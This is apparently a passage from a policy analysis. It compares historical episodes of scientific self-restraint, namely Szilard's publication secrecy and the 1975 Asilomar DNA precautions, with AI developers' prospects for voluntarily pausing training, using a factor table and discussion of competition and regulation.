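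The two most successful cases involved small groups of scientists. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to stop publishing results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. In the 1970s, biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. Restraint seemed more likely when the five factors below were present, but the fellow warned that six cases, several of them from biology, were too few for firm conclusions.

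| Factor | Physicists, 1939–40 | Biologists, 1975 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk seems real | Yes, war with Germany | Yes, worrying experiments | Yes, after the summer's break-ins |
| Government may step in if they don't act | No | Yes, a major motive | Yes in Europe and some states, doubtful federally |
| The field is small | Yes | Yes | Few leading developers, but a large industry |
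| Gatekeepers help | Yes, journals and the National Academy of Sciences | Yes, journals | None known to have acted |
| Respected scientists support it | Yes, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi | Yes, though some voted against | Some |

AI developers compare fairly well on this list, but the list leaves out competition. Szilard's secrecy kept information from the rival he feared, while a pause in AI training gives rivals time to catch up. The biologists were mostly academics with little revenue to lose, and they asked everyone in their field to stop at the same time. Neither Szilard nor the biologists had to give up customers to a competitor. The DNA makers are a closer match because they were companies selling a product. Four of them controlled about 80% of the market, and large drug companies that bought from them pressed for screening. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers,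 but none are known to have made a pause in training a condition of buying.

Governments usually made these voluntary rules official later, but did not always make them stricter. The National Institutes of Health made the biologists' precautions a condition of its funding. The US health department's guidance on screening DNA orders was weaker than either standard the companies had already agreed on. If the White House makes its September accord with AI companies binding, the binding rules will depend heavily on what the companies have written into their own rules by then.
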